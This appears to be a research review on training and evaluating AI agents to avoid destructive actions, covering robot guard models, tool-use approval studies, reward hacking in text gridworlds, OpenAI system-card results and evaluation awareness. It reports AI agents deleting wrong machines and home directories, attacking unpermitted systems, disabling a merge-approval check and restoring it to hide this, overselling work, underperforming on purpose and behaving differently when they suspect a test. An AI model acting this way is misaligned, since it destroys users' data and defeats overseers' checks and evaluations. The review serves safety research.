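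*EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements of a robot arm. For example, a robot told to clear a desk can safely pick up a book in the ordinary scene. In the trap version, a heavy object rests on the book and falls when the robot removes it. In a third version, the safe twin, the heavy object sits beside the book, where it looks just as odd but does no harm. Five models caused accidents in 79% to 93% of the traps and in at most 1.4% of the safe twins. They mostly carried out the same movements whatever the layout.

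To fix this, the researchers trained a separate guard model instead of retraining the robots. The guard is a vision-language model that takes the scene and the proposed action as input and predicts whether the result will be harmful. If it predicts harm, it blocks the action and the robot has to plan again. The training data covered seven categories of trap and included harmless scenes. The guard reduced accidents by an average of 76 points, and it did almost as well on scene templates left out of its training.

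For the harder test, the researchers asked GPT-5 to invent new hazards. They gave it the harmless task, the available objects and their properties, and the safe layout, but not the seven categories, the rules for placing objects or any training data. They discarded proposals that resembled their existing designs, which left two, and finalized the tasks before running the guard. In one task, opening a drawer makes an object fall out of a gap, and in the other, a door swings into an object.

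| Robot controller | Accidents with guard, left-out templates | Accidents with guard, GPT-5's hazards | Accidents without guard, GPT-5's hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 10.7% | 22.5% | 90.0% |
| π0 | 5.7% | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| RT-2 | 9.3% | 30.0% | 82.5% |

Across all three controllers, the guard cut accidents on the new hazards from 84.2% to 24.2%, while success in safe scenes fell from 63.3% to 55.8%. The guard still let through nearly three times as many accidents as on the left-out templates. The new hazards weren't obviously harder for the robots, which failed about as often on them without a guard as they had on the old ones. A developer who tested only on fresh samples from the original generator would have greatly overestimated how well the guard would work on the new hazards.

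Only the drawer in this test might count as a new hazard form, because the swinging door works like one of the seven training categories. The published figures combine the two tasks, so the drawer's accident rate could be anywhere from 0%, if none of the 29 remaining accidents involved it, to 48%, if all of them did.

Nobody tested the same vision-language model without trap training on GPT-5's hazards. Its accident rate there might have been close to the trained guard's 24.2%, in which case the apparent transfer would mostly reflect abilities the model had before training. On the original traps, the untrained model already had an accident rate of only 25.7%, or 20.3% when prompted to reason about safety. Training clearly helped on those traps, reducing accidents to 7.1%, and it also raised success in safe scenes.

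This result is for a guard, which only has to judge actions that something else proposes. Liu and colleagues also trained a robot controller on examples of careful behaviour and ran it without a guard. It still caused accidents in 49.3% of traps and succeeded in only 37.9% of safe scenes. Success with a guard therefore may not carry over to an agent trained on the same hazards, although training the agent itself could still work for a language model, which knows far more than a robot controller. For coding agents, a comparable guard would read a proposed command together with the evidence in the project, and an independent author would have to write the projects used to test it.

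### A habit of asking that stayed with its tools

Kovalenko and Redchych's study of office and shopping tools defines harm more exactly. Each simulated tool has a declared effect, and a program, rather than a judge model, replays the model's calls to check three rules. The model must get the user's approval before any irreversible action, must not repeat an action such as sending an email, and must read the current data before changing it.

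On office tools like those in training, the untrained main model made 94 irreversible calls without approval in 498 tasks, and the first trained version made none. On the unfamiliar shop tools, however, such calls were more frequent after training than before. When the user wanted to buy something, the trained versions paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 tasks. If the simulated user then objected to the wording of the answer, the model sometimes paid a second time.

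The third rule, that the model must read an order before changing its delivery address, is the closest to checking for a backup, and it also transferred badly. The rate of correct address changes fell from 88% to between 38% and 45% because the trained models skipped the reading. Three smaller models showed the same pattern, with unapproved irreversible calls in the shop rising from 1 to 45, from 2 to 6 and from 2 to 39 after training.

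The version trained with effect labels and some renamed tools made 50% of its purchases after a confirmation, compared with 32% without those changes. The labels were always correct, so the result doesn't show what the model would do if a label were missing or misleading.

The study also trained the main model on pairs of good and bad actions to teach it to prefer the good ones. The bad actions included going ahead without approval. Unapproved irreversible calls in the shop fell to 5, compared with 24 for a version that continued training on good examples alone. But the share of shop tasks completed also fell, from 83.7% to 67.1%. Because the pairs covered many other kinds of mistakes, this result doesn't show that the training on approval caused the drop in completed tasks.

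Teaching the model to decline requests had the opposite effect. After training on examples in which the available tools didn't fit the request, the main model made 64 unapproved irreversible calls in the shop. Kovalenko and Redchych suspect that the model had learned to choose between declining and acting, and had stopped asking first. A hazard generator that rewards only refusal or completion could have the same result.

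### When no attempt is safe

These experiments taught safe actions mostly by example. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can reinforce a safe action only after the agent tries one. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* shows what can happen if the agent never does. It turns the AI Safety Gridworlds into text and trains language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of the games.

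In one game, a short route to the goal crosses a tile that the designers want the agent to avoid. A supervisor punishes the agent for using the tile, but is sometimes absent. The models quickly learned to take the short route and never discovered the strategy of always going round the tile, even when the supervisor was absent. In another game, the agent earns points for driving over arrows on a race track. The models drove back and forth over a single arrow instead of completing laps. In both games the training reward differs from a hidden safety score, which partly explains the models' behaviour.

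A third game is a cleaner test because its reward matches the safety score. The agent has to cross an island without stepping into the water, and it loses a point for each step. The smaller models seldom reached the goal. Drowning at once lost fewer points than wandering until time ran out, so training reinforced walking into the water. Only the largest model avoided this outcome, and in only one of its training runs. In the fourth game, where the agent has to get past lava, models of every size improved, presumably because some of their early attempts reached the goal.

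To try to fix the failures, the researchers assigned credit to single steps instead of whole episodes, told the model to explore, let it see more of its own history, and rewarded randomness in its output. None of these produced the safe behaviour. The model took longer to find the shortcut when told to explore, but training then went the same way as before.

The algorithm explains part of the problem. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model makes several attempts from the same starting point, four in this study, and training compares them. In the usual version, an attempt with reward $R_i$ gets the advantage

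$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward of the group and $\sigma_R$ its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If all four earn the same reward, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from them.

The invented rewards from earlier are 1 for finishing safely, −9 for finishing by destroying the only copy, and −1 for refusing. An agent that never looks for a second copy before deleting a folder earns −9 on all four attempts at a hazardous project and 1 on all four attempts at its safe twin. Because all four attempts at each project earn the same reward, the agent learns nothing from either, and a larger penalty or any number of new folder names would not change this.

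If two of the four attempts refuse, each refusal in the hazardous project has an advantage of 1 and each deletion has an advantage of −1. In the safe twin, the signs are reversed. If the agent can't tell the projects apart without a check, the two updates cancel. Raising the penalty for destruction to 1,000 doesn't help, because dividing by $\sigma_R$ removes the scale (though some versions of the algorithm skip that division). An attempt that checks first receives a reward of 1 in both projects, so training would favour checking, but only if some attempts include it. If one attempt in 1,000 includes a check, about one group in 250 contains such an attempt.

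Randomized training therefore needs a source of first careful attempts. SafeAgent's fourth step might provide these, because explanations of what went wrong led the agent to actions it hadn't chosen by itself. After five rounds, the evaluator accepted over 80% of these actions. A developer could first train a model to imitate such examples, then use reinforcement learning in varied projects with safe twins to remove needless hesitation. This seems sensible given the weaknesses of imitation in the tool studies, but none of these experiments tested the combination.

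The researchers tested the game in which a box can get stuck in a corner only on larger models, which they did not train further. The four models' average losses ranged from 6.4 to 9.5 of the 10 points at stake in the hidden score. The researchers didn't tell the models in the prompts that trapping the box was undesirable, and the result doesn't show what training on many such boxes would do.

### The missing ablation

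None of these experiments trains an agent to avoid destructive actions while varying names, layout, tools, warnings and hazard form separately. SafeAgent's scenarios differ in whatever ways its generator happens to produce. Kovalenko and Redchych come closest, but they changed tool names and effect labels together. Without an experiment that varies these features separately, a designer can't know which kinds of variation are worth the effort.

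Such an experiment, called an ablation, would train the same model on several sets of episodes, each with a different axis left unrandomized. That axis can be held constant, to test whether robustness carries over to a kind of variation the agent has never encountered, or tied to the harm, to test whether the agent exploits a cue that a designer forgot to remove. The table gives possible settings.

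| Axis | Constant | Tied to the harm | Randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | every folder is called "data" | only copies are called "prod", duplicates are not | names drawn independently of the harm |
| Layout | every folder is inside the project | only copies are outside, duplicates inside | either place for both |
| Tools | always `rm` | hazardous episodes use `rsync --delete`, safe ones `rm` | either tool for both |
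| Warnings | never printed | printed in hazardous episodes only | printed in some of both |
| Hazard form | missing backup only | does not apply | several forms, each with safe twins |

This makes eleven training sets: one with everything randomized, one with everything constant, five with a single axis constant and four with a single axis tied to the harm. All should have the same number of episodes, the same share of hazards and a working way to check. The model should also see the same examples of careful behaviour before training begins, so that a failure to explore isn't mistaken for a failure to generalize.

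Each axis then needs its own test, with values that no agent saw in training. Let $D_k$ be the share of hazardous episodes in the test for axis $k$ in which an agent destroys something. The share of the benefit that transfers from the other axes is

$$\frac{D_k(\text{all constant}) - D_k(\text{only } k \text{ constant})}{D_k(\text{all constant}) - D_k(\text{all randomized})}.$$

A value near 1 for hazard form would mean that training on varied names, layouts, tools and warnings had taught agents to anticipate new kinds of accident. A value near 0 would mean that designers have to put those kinds of accident into the training themselves. The same tests should include matching scenarios without the hazard, with a separate count of how often the agent refuses or stalls.

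The tests would have to be much larger than SafeAgent's 32 cases. To distinguish a destruction rate of 5% from one of 10%, at the usual 5% significance level and with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference, a researcher needs about 430 independent hazardous episodes for each agent. Each set also needs several training runs, and three per set would make 33 in total. One of Kovalenko and Redchych's training runs took about 10 hours on a single graphics processor, so at that rate the whole experiment would take roughly 340 hours. Reinforcement learning in real sandboxes would need more computing, but a university group could easily run a first version with a small model and imitation learning.

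The design should include two comparisons from the existing studies. Every test has to include the untrained model. Kovalenko and Redchych found that their untrained model was more careful with unfamiliar tools than most of its trained versions, and EnvTrap's transfer result is hard to interpret without this comparison. Somebody who hasn't seen the generator should also write a final set of hazards, preferably many more than two, and run a careless script on each to make sure the hazard destroys something.

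## Evidence from deployed coding agents

OpenAI trained at least one of its coding models against a particular form of destructive action, then published scores for a series of successive models. Some of these models later caused other kinds of damage on real machines. This allows a rough comparison between a hazard that developers trained against and hazards that they may not have trained against. The comparison is less controlled than an ablation, which would test many versions of the same model.

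### A simulated user who keeps editing files

Existing Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the session. OpenAI responded by training GPT-5.2-Codex (December 2025) with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarding the model for leaving those edits alone.

Suppose an agent is rewriting a file that calculates invoices, and the user corrects the tax rate in the same file while the agent is working. The agent notices a change it didn't make. Running `git checkout invoice.py` would restore the version last saved in Git and give the agent a clean start, but it would also discard the new tax rate. A careful agent works around the correction, or asks the user what to do if the two sets of edits can't be combined. Codex's default sandbox wouldn't prevent the loss, because it confines the agent's edits to the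 project folder, where the invoice file is.

If the simulated user chose different files and edits each time, this was procedural randomization with a single hazard form. OpenAI's account doesn't cover how much the edits varied or mention safe twins, such as an episode in which the user has changed a file by accident and wants the change undone. Without such twins, an agent could learn never to touch a change it didn't make, even when the user asks it to.

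Scores on OpenAI's test rose from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex to 0.70 for GPT-5.1-Codex, 0.75 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Nearly all of the improvement came before GPT-5.2-Codex, the model whose training OpenAI describes. Reliably distinguishing 0.75 from 0.76 would take about 29,000 test tasks per model.

The simulated user may still have had an effect. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already trained with one, the two models should score about the same. The training might also have prevented a decline that other changes to the model would have caused. Telling these possibilities apart would require a control. Even a large gain would have been weak evidence of how the model handles new forms of hazard, because the training and the test were both about preserving the user's edits.

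### The later scores

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports newer results for the flagship model, Sol, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. The test measures whether a model can complete a task without overwriting user changes and data that OpenAI has deliberately put in its way. The last column of the table divides one score by the other, which assumes that both describe the same runs.

| Model | Avoided damage | Avoided damage and finished correctly | Correct share of undamaging runs |
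|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 | 44% |

These scores are comparable only with others in the same card, so setting them beside the December scores doesn't establish that avoidance rose from 0.76 to 0.88 in half a year. The test may have changed in between, and OpenAI warns that its figures for older models come from recent versions of those models and can differ from the ones it published at launch.

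An agent that does nothing scores a perfect 1 on avoidance, so the combined score is a useful addition. However, it treats a run that overwrote the user's work the same as a run that only failed a difficult task. GPT-5.5 and Sol both have a combined score of 0.44, for example, even though Sol damaged something in 17% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 12%.

If each run scores 1 point for finishing without damage, −10 for causing damage and 0 otherwise (invented values), GPT-5.5 averages −0.76 and Sol −1.26. A developer who compared the two models only on the combined score would see no difference.

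### A prompt that asks for caution

GPT-5.5 and Sol may also have been tested under different prompting. For earlier cards, OpenAI tested and deployed its models with extra prompting meant to keep them from overwriting things. It trained GPT-5.6 to maintain a high standard without such prompting, partly so that the model could work more independently. OpenAI doesn't specify whether GPT-5.5 had the extra prompting when it scored 0.88.

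If GPT-5.5 had the prompt, Sol came within five points of it without one, which would suggest that training had replaced much of the prompt's effect. Otherwise, Sol is just somewhat more careless than GPT-5.5. A developer could find out by running both models with and without the prompt, which would also show how much each model's caution depends on being told to be cautious.

A prompt like this can act as a hazard cue. If it appears in every episode where damage lowers reward, training doesn't require the model to be cautious without it. A programmer who later builds a product on the model may leave it out of the system prompt. Qu and colleagues saw a similar dependence in Claude Code when they removed the statement of what the user had authorized.

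A cautious prompt is only partly comparable to a folder name, because the prompt is also an instruction, and a model should become more careful when the developer asks it to. The model would be wrong, though, to treat the absence of that instruction as permission. OpenAI describes something close to this mistake in its own coding models. It attributes much of their misbehaviour to eagerness to finish and to an assumption that anything is allowed unless clearly prohibited.

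Prompts can also make agents overstep. OpenAI found that Sol went beyond what users wanted more often when the system prompt stressed persistence, so it seems worth varying the system prompt separately. A generator could choose among cautious, neutral and pushy prompts while keeping the same penalty for destroying the only copy of something. A pushy prompt would then encourage persistence without implying that the user's data no longer mattered.

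### Damage by other routes

During internal use at OpenAI, a user authorized Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in OpenAI's anonymized account. When Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed their worktrees, which are extra working copies of a project, though the machines themselves may have survived. Sol later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone, and it stopped when the user objected. OpenAI calls this "destructive cleanup".

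The user's work at risk, like the simulated user's edits, had not yet been saved to the project's history, but the agent endangered it in a different way. An agent could pass OpenAI's overwrite test by learning not to revert edits that appear while it is working, and still do this. It would have stopped if it had learned to look for unsaved work before removing anything.

One failure outside the test about overwriting isn't enough to conclude that Sol had learned the narrower rule, because Sol damaged something in 17% of runs even on that test. OpenAI also hasn't published which hazards GPT-5.6 trained on, and they may have included identifying the wrong machine.

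Sol's other accidents destroyed far more. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI confirmed the model had wiped users' home directories "in a handful" of cases. Running in Full Access Mode with no sandbox, the model tried to point the variable `HOME` at a temporary folder and mistakenly deleted the real home directory. OpenAI called it an honest mistake.

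A shell makes this mistake easy. The line `HOME=/tmp/scratch npm test` sets the variable for that one command only. If the agent then tidies up with `rm -rf "$HOME"`, the variable has its old value again, and the command deletes everything the user keeps in their home directory. The same thing can happen if each tool call starts a fresh shell, because a value that the agent set in one call has disappeared by the next. (This is a plausible sequence, not one that OpenAI has confirmed.)

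An agent could run that line many times in training without penalty, because a disposable sandbox often has nothing of value in its home directory. A generator can make the line hazardous by putting irreplaceable files in the home directory, checking them afterwards, and varying whether a variable persists from one call to the next.

These cases show that the accidents can happen, but not how often. Five wiped home directories would be one in 2,000 sessions if agents had run 10,000 sessions with full access, and one in 2 million if they had run 10 million (both totals are invented). Public reports are also a skewed sample, because people who lose years of files are more likely to complain publicly than people who restore them from a backup.

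A new model can also cause more accidents without being more careless, if people trust it with longer jobs and fewer restrictions. To control for this, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 and Sol each continue internal coding sessions from the same saved points. Sol more often took actions that OpenAI rates at severity 3, meaning a reasonable user would not expect them and would strongly object. The increase was about as large as the one OpenAI saw when monitoring Sol's real internal use, although the absolute rates were low in both. Severity 3 includes deleting cloud data without approval, but also disabling monitoring and uploading private data, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that destructive actions became more common.

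### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's next flagship, Astra, did much better than Sol on tests of this general kind. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes workplace tasks in email, web browsers, project management software and similar applications. The instructions are ambiguous and the resources look alike, but every task can be completed safely. Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and Astra in 0.0%. These are not coding tasks, so the figures have no bearing on the overwrite scores.

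That difference disappeared when the models had the default confirmation policy, an instruction that lists when to stop and ask the user. Astra and all three GPT-5.6 models then had a rate of 0.0%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as significantly less likely than Sol to take "misaligned and potentially destructive actions", but its examples include unauthorized transactions and excessive access as well as data loss. In the default setup, Astra's advantage comes from categories other than the one OpenAI labels destructive.

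A rate of zero also means little without the number of attempts, which isn't given with the table. Given 100 chances to destroy something, a model that did so as often as Sol without the policy would still have about a 5% chance of a clean record. OpenAI also counts service disruptions separately, though disabling a service can do as much harm as deleting a file. With the policy, Astra disrupted a service in 0.3% of cases, compared with 1.0% for Sol.

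OpenAI also makes a claim about generalization, which matters more for randomized training. It taught Astra its behavioural principles with a large, varied set of examples, then tested the model in situations outside that training, some of which it built only after training ended. In one such test, the model should respect a barrier it has just hit, such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for a way round the barrier in 64% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, and Astra in 19%.

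A second test comes closer to a held-out hazard form. In a very difficult hacking exercise, the model must break into one system and retrieve a secret string. OpenAI planted another copy of the string in a neighbouring system that is easier to attack but isn't a permitted target. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the neighbouring system in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. Training had penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks, but OpenAI had built no training environments designed to reproduce this situation. OpenAI treats the results as some evidence of generalization, but warns that avoiding violations on two planted systems doesn't guarantee the same behaviour in other settings.

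The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, wrote its own version of the problem, and Astra failed it more often. According to the card, in simulated hacking exercises with internet access apparently left on by accident, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out internet use. Both numbers are harder to interpret because Astra often suspected that the environment was a simulation.

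The gap between OpenAI's zero and the Institute's 12% resembles what Liu and colleagues found when someone other than the designers wrote the hazards. But the two tests differ in many ways, so who wrote the hazards may not explain the gap. The drop from 60 runs to 2 is easier to interpret because only the instructions changed. Astra mostly obeys stated boundaries but is much less reliable about those it has to infer. Users who ask an agent to tidy a folder seldom list what it must not delete, so most accidental deletions cross boundaries that the agent had to infer.

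OpenAI repeated its comparison on 54,218 tasks from internal coding sessions. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above and Sol received 73, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The four Astra cases that OpenAI describes involved a borrowed credential, a weakened deployment check, a bypassed access control and excessive permissions for an automated helper, and none involved lost data.

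Part of the decrease could also come from the monitor, because it relied largely on the models' written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's. On a test of destructive actions on a user's files, a monitor that read only the reasoning did worse with Astra, even when the two models reasoned at similar length. OpenAI expects that highly destructive actions would usually be visible from the commands alone, which limits the problem for actions like wiping a disk but not for less conspicuous ones like overwriting a file.

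None of this evidence isolates the effect of varied training. OpenAI says it made changes at every stage of Astra's training, from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. Astra's better alignment is equally compatible with three explanations: varied examples teach general caution, a more capable model better understands what users want, or OpenAI added training on more kinds of accident.

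### Longer jobs and edited permissions

In late September 2026 OpenAI added results for dots, agents powered by Astra that stay active and handle a stream of tasks for one user. In one test, a dot completes an opening task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one, all in the same environment. What the dot is allowed to touch often changes between tasks without the user saying so, and the dot has to infer it from business records and earlier decisions. Moderate overreach, such as editing a shared document when the task didn't call for it, appeared in 8.6% of samples with five intervening tasks and 19.7% with ten. There were no severe cases.

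A hazard generator should probably also vary the number of earlier tasks. An agent that is careful in a fresh project may be less careful in its twelfth task, when it still has permissions and assumptions left over from the first. A training set made only of short, separate episodes would not expose this problem.

OpenAI has also used something like safe twins in reverse. Codex's Auto-review feature uses another model to approve or block commands that would run outside the sandbox. To test it for dots, OpenAI took recorded sessions from its employees and had Astra edit them so that an acceptable action became unacceptable, for example by deleting the sentence in which the user allowed it. OpenAI made 30 such cases for each of six categories, including destructive actions. To check for over-caution, it also replayed 5,000 unedited requests to see how many the reviewer would block.

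Because this method starts from real work, no designer has to invent the names, tools and clutter. Developers could use the same edits to make training episodes, but those episodes would have the same limits as the source. Employees at an AI company probably keep their files differently from employees at a small accounting firm, and a grader cannot check whether another copy of the data exists because an edited transcript has no disk to inspect.

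### Counting misbehaviour in real sessions

Researchers have also tried to measure how often coding agents misbehave by reviewing real coding sessions. They collected 8,600 transcripts from the public SWE-chat dataset and from their own use of coding agents, then had a language model, Claude Opus 5, judge each transcript against two written rubrics. One covers overselling, where the agent leads the user to believe that its work is more complete or better tested than it is. The other covers monitor evasion, where the agent weakens or skips a check on its own work.

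For monitor evasion, the judge looks for a check that applies to the agent's work, such as tests that run before changes are saved. It then looks for an act that weakened the check, and drops the case if the user knowingly allowed that act. A case counts even if the agent later corrects the problem. A case is severe if the conduct was blatant or the consequences were serious, for instance if unreviewed code was deployed or the agent did something destructive and hard to reverse. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argued the agent's side in every severe case and could overturn the verdict.

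The researchers found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. Neither figure measures how often agents take destructive actions, because an agent that deletes the wrong folder without bypassing a check, and honestly reports what it did, is not counted in either. The rates also depend heavily on which users are in the sample. One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules for an agent to break.

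It is hard to judge from a transcript whether data was lost. A line such as `rm -rf results` doesn't show whether another copy of the folder exists, and under the rubric, the judge had to treat uncertain cases as not severe. Counting destructive actions would require a snapshot of the disk before and after each session, which few users would share.

One of the severe cases shows why the snapshot wouldn't be enough either. The agent needed another person's approval to merge its changes into a project's main branch. It switched off this requirement, merged the changes and switched the requirement back on. The settings then looked the same as before, so only a record of the agent's commands could reveal what it had done.

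The study can't rank models, because each one worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. Comparisons between developers are no more reliable. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on OpenAI's card, calls Sol "a lot worse at this than Opus and Fable", two of Anthropic's models, but gives no numbers. "This" covers both destructive actions and resistance to planted instructions. Testing the claim would require giving each company's model the same projects, permissions and system prompt, then checking what was left on the disk.

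## Signs of a test that survive randomization

A generator can give every episode new names, tools, warnings and accidents, but every episode is still an exercise. A program wrote the files, the user doesn't exist, and nobody loses anything when the agent deletes a folder. An agent that is careful only in exercises therefore earns the same reward in training as one that is careful everywhere. How much that matters depends on whether agents can recognize an exercise and whether they act differently when they do.

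### What gives a generated project away

Real projects have version histories with commits made at odd hours by people who have since left. A generator that writes a whole history at once may date forty commits a minute apart and give them all the same author. It may also fill the customer records with people named Jane Doe who have addresses at `example.com`. In the generated environment, nobody else is logged in, no other program is using the files, and the task leads straight to the hazard. If a request to free disk space leads to a directory with just three folders, one of them irreplaceable, a model that has read about AI safety tests may well guess that it is in one.

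Designers can remove each of these signs once they notice it, but models notice others. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) simulated coding sessions in which the agent had to edit a write-protected file. One model, Kimi K3, speculated that the lock was a "test/sandbox mechanism". It also thought an invented hash (a string that identifies a version of some data) looked like a "fake mocked value".

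*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. A request that leads straight to a trap is a problem with the task, while an unconvincing hash is a problem with the environment. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) isolated the environment by starting simulated sessions with the first message from 50 real ones. They then showed the model under test the simulated and real sessions for the same task and asked which was more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 chose the simulated session less than 20% of the time, even with the best single method of improving it. An ordinary request therefore doesn't make an artificial computer convincing. (In these simulations, another language model made up the output of every command.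 A generator that writes real files to a disk would avoid some of its mistakes.)

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how easy typical tests are to recognize. They collected conversations and test runs by GPT-5.2, then had separate copies of the model classify each one as real use or an evaluation. They also counted how often the original model reasoned about grading or monitoring.

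| Where the task came from | Classified as an evaluation | Reasoned about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulations built from real conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| SWE-bench, a public coding test | 100% | 29.1% |
| MonorepoBench, a private coding test | 99.5% | 16.9% |
| Tests of reward hacking (cheating for a high score) | 100% | 76.0% |

The classifier seemed to rely largely on obvious format features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named `solution.py`. SWE-bench takes its tasks from real open-source projects, so real code isn't enough to make an episode look like real work. The model may also have recognized a famous benchmark.

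### Careful in exercises, or careless in them

An agent could learn to be careful only when a project looks like the hazard generator's work. This is especially likely if developers mix hazard training with ordinary coding exercises. Suppose 10% of episodes come from the hazard generator, and half of those contain a folder with the only copy of some data. The other 90% are coding exercises where every folder is disposable. Suppose also that the agent loses 1 point for checking a folder and 100 points for destroying an only copy. An agent that never checks loses 5 points per episode on average, and one that always checks loses 1. An agent that checks only in projects that look like the hazard generator's work loses 0.1.

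Training would therefore favour the agent that recognizes the generator. On a real laptop, which may look more like the ordinary exercises, that agent would delete folders without checking. Randomizing names inside the hazard generator wouldn't help, because the mixture of exercises would still link the generator's style to danger. Developers can weaken this link by putting hazards into the ordinary exercises too and grading the damage there.

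Agents can also make the opposite mistake. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI warns that a model may act carelessly because it mistakenly believes it is in a toy environment. A grader that penalizes damage discourages this in training, but many coding exercises have no such grader. An agent may learn to be careless in those exercises, and could then do real damage if it mistakes a real machine for an exercise even once. Real systems can look like tests, since new companies have tidy repositories and real databases contain placeholder customers. In the table, the classifier mistook about one real conversation in 19 for an evaluation, often because the user was informally testing the model or asking for help with a school assignment.

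This mistake may already have contributed to real incidents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card notes that other developers' models have acted outside their permitted scope after wrongly stating that parts of their environment were simulated. Those statements don't prove that the belief caused the actions, since a model could also make them to excuse something it was going to do anyway.

### Metagaming during training

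The last column of the table reports metagaming, or reasoning about how one's work will be graded, rewarded or monitored. Metagaming is broader than evaluation awareness, which is the belief that the situation is a test. An agent that reasons about whether a hidden check will inspect a folder is metagaming even if it has formed no belief about whether the folder is real.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) traces this reasoning through part of the training of o3, an earlier OpenAI model. This stage rewarded only capabilities and came before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included no alignment environments. Apollo Research and OpenAI had reported this rise in 2025. That share stayed at zero on capability tests,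 but metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in an environment where the reasoning hardly changed in length.

Later models show a weaker version of the trend. OpenAI found metagaming in GPT-5.6's training as well as in its tests. The rate varied greatly between datasets and training steps but rose slightly overall. Almost none of the flagged cases were harmless references to rules, such as safety policies the model should remember. OpenAI found very little metagaming in simulations built from real traffic and much more in some tests, particularly those with impossible coding tasks. Astra's training also showed a slight increase that varied by dataset.

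The order of training may matter too. A discussion of *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* quotes researchers who saw reasoning about reward increase when capabilities training followed safety training, though they hadn't studied this in depth. If later training can also change how an agent handles hazards, developers who train an agent on hazards and then on ordinary coding should measure its behaviour again after the coding training.

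The differences between datasets could help the designer of a generator. If a model mentions graders far more often in one set of generated projects than in another, something about the first set probably looks artificial. A low rate is less informative, because a model can suspect a test without saying so in its reasoning.

### Does the suspicion change what agents do?

Measurements so far show that models can recognize many tests and sometimes mention being tested. The claim that suspecting a test makes them careful is an inference. OpenAI has another model read the tested model's reasoning and judge whether suspicion affected the result, but warns that this judgment can't establish cause.

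Schoen and Nitishinskaya compare a late version of o3 from the capabilities stage of training with the model that OpenAI released. On a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On a test where a high score leads to an unwelcome consequence, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour, here deliberate underperformance, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. If suspicion mainly made the model behave well, the two rates should have moved in opposite directions. The researchers can't tell whether metagaming really fell on the first test or whether the model stopped writing such thoughts down.

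The 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI provides better evidence. According to Schoen and Nitishinskaya, the released o3 occasionally wrote remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment", and the study found that this causally influenced how often it misbehaved. A model's belief that it is being tested can therefore affect its actions, at least in o3, but the study tested for deception and similar behaviour, not file deletion.

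OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limits on its alignment results for Astra. It replayed internal coding sessions with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replays and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. Several different models had produced the originals, which may explain part of the gap.

OpenAI then excluded every session in which either model had shown such awareness. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all sessions. Openly stated suspicion therefore doesn't account for Astra's advantage. The comparison can't rule out unstated suspicion, and excluding sessions doesn't show how a model would have behaved in them if it had held different beliefs.

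Apollo Research was more cautious about its own tests of Astra. It found stated evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Given those rates and the short testing time, it believes Astra's low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence either way. A developer whose agent spares every precious folder in an obviously artificial test should probably be just as cautious about that result.

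Making a test more realistic changes the model's belief less directly. When Ahlqvist and colleagues did this, the score for worrying behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. They traced the drop to changes in the scenarios. GPT-5.5's high scores had come mostly from drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic versions no longer contained the situations that triggered these steps. The drop therefore doesn't show what GPT-5.5 would do in the old situations if it believed they were real. They also cite a study of Gemini agents in which sabotage fell almost to zero, but that study increased realism and reduced the nudges to misbehave at the same time.

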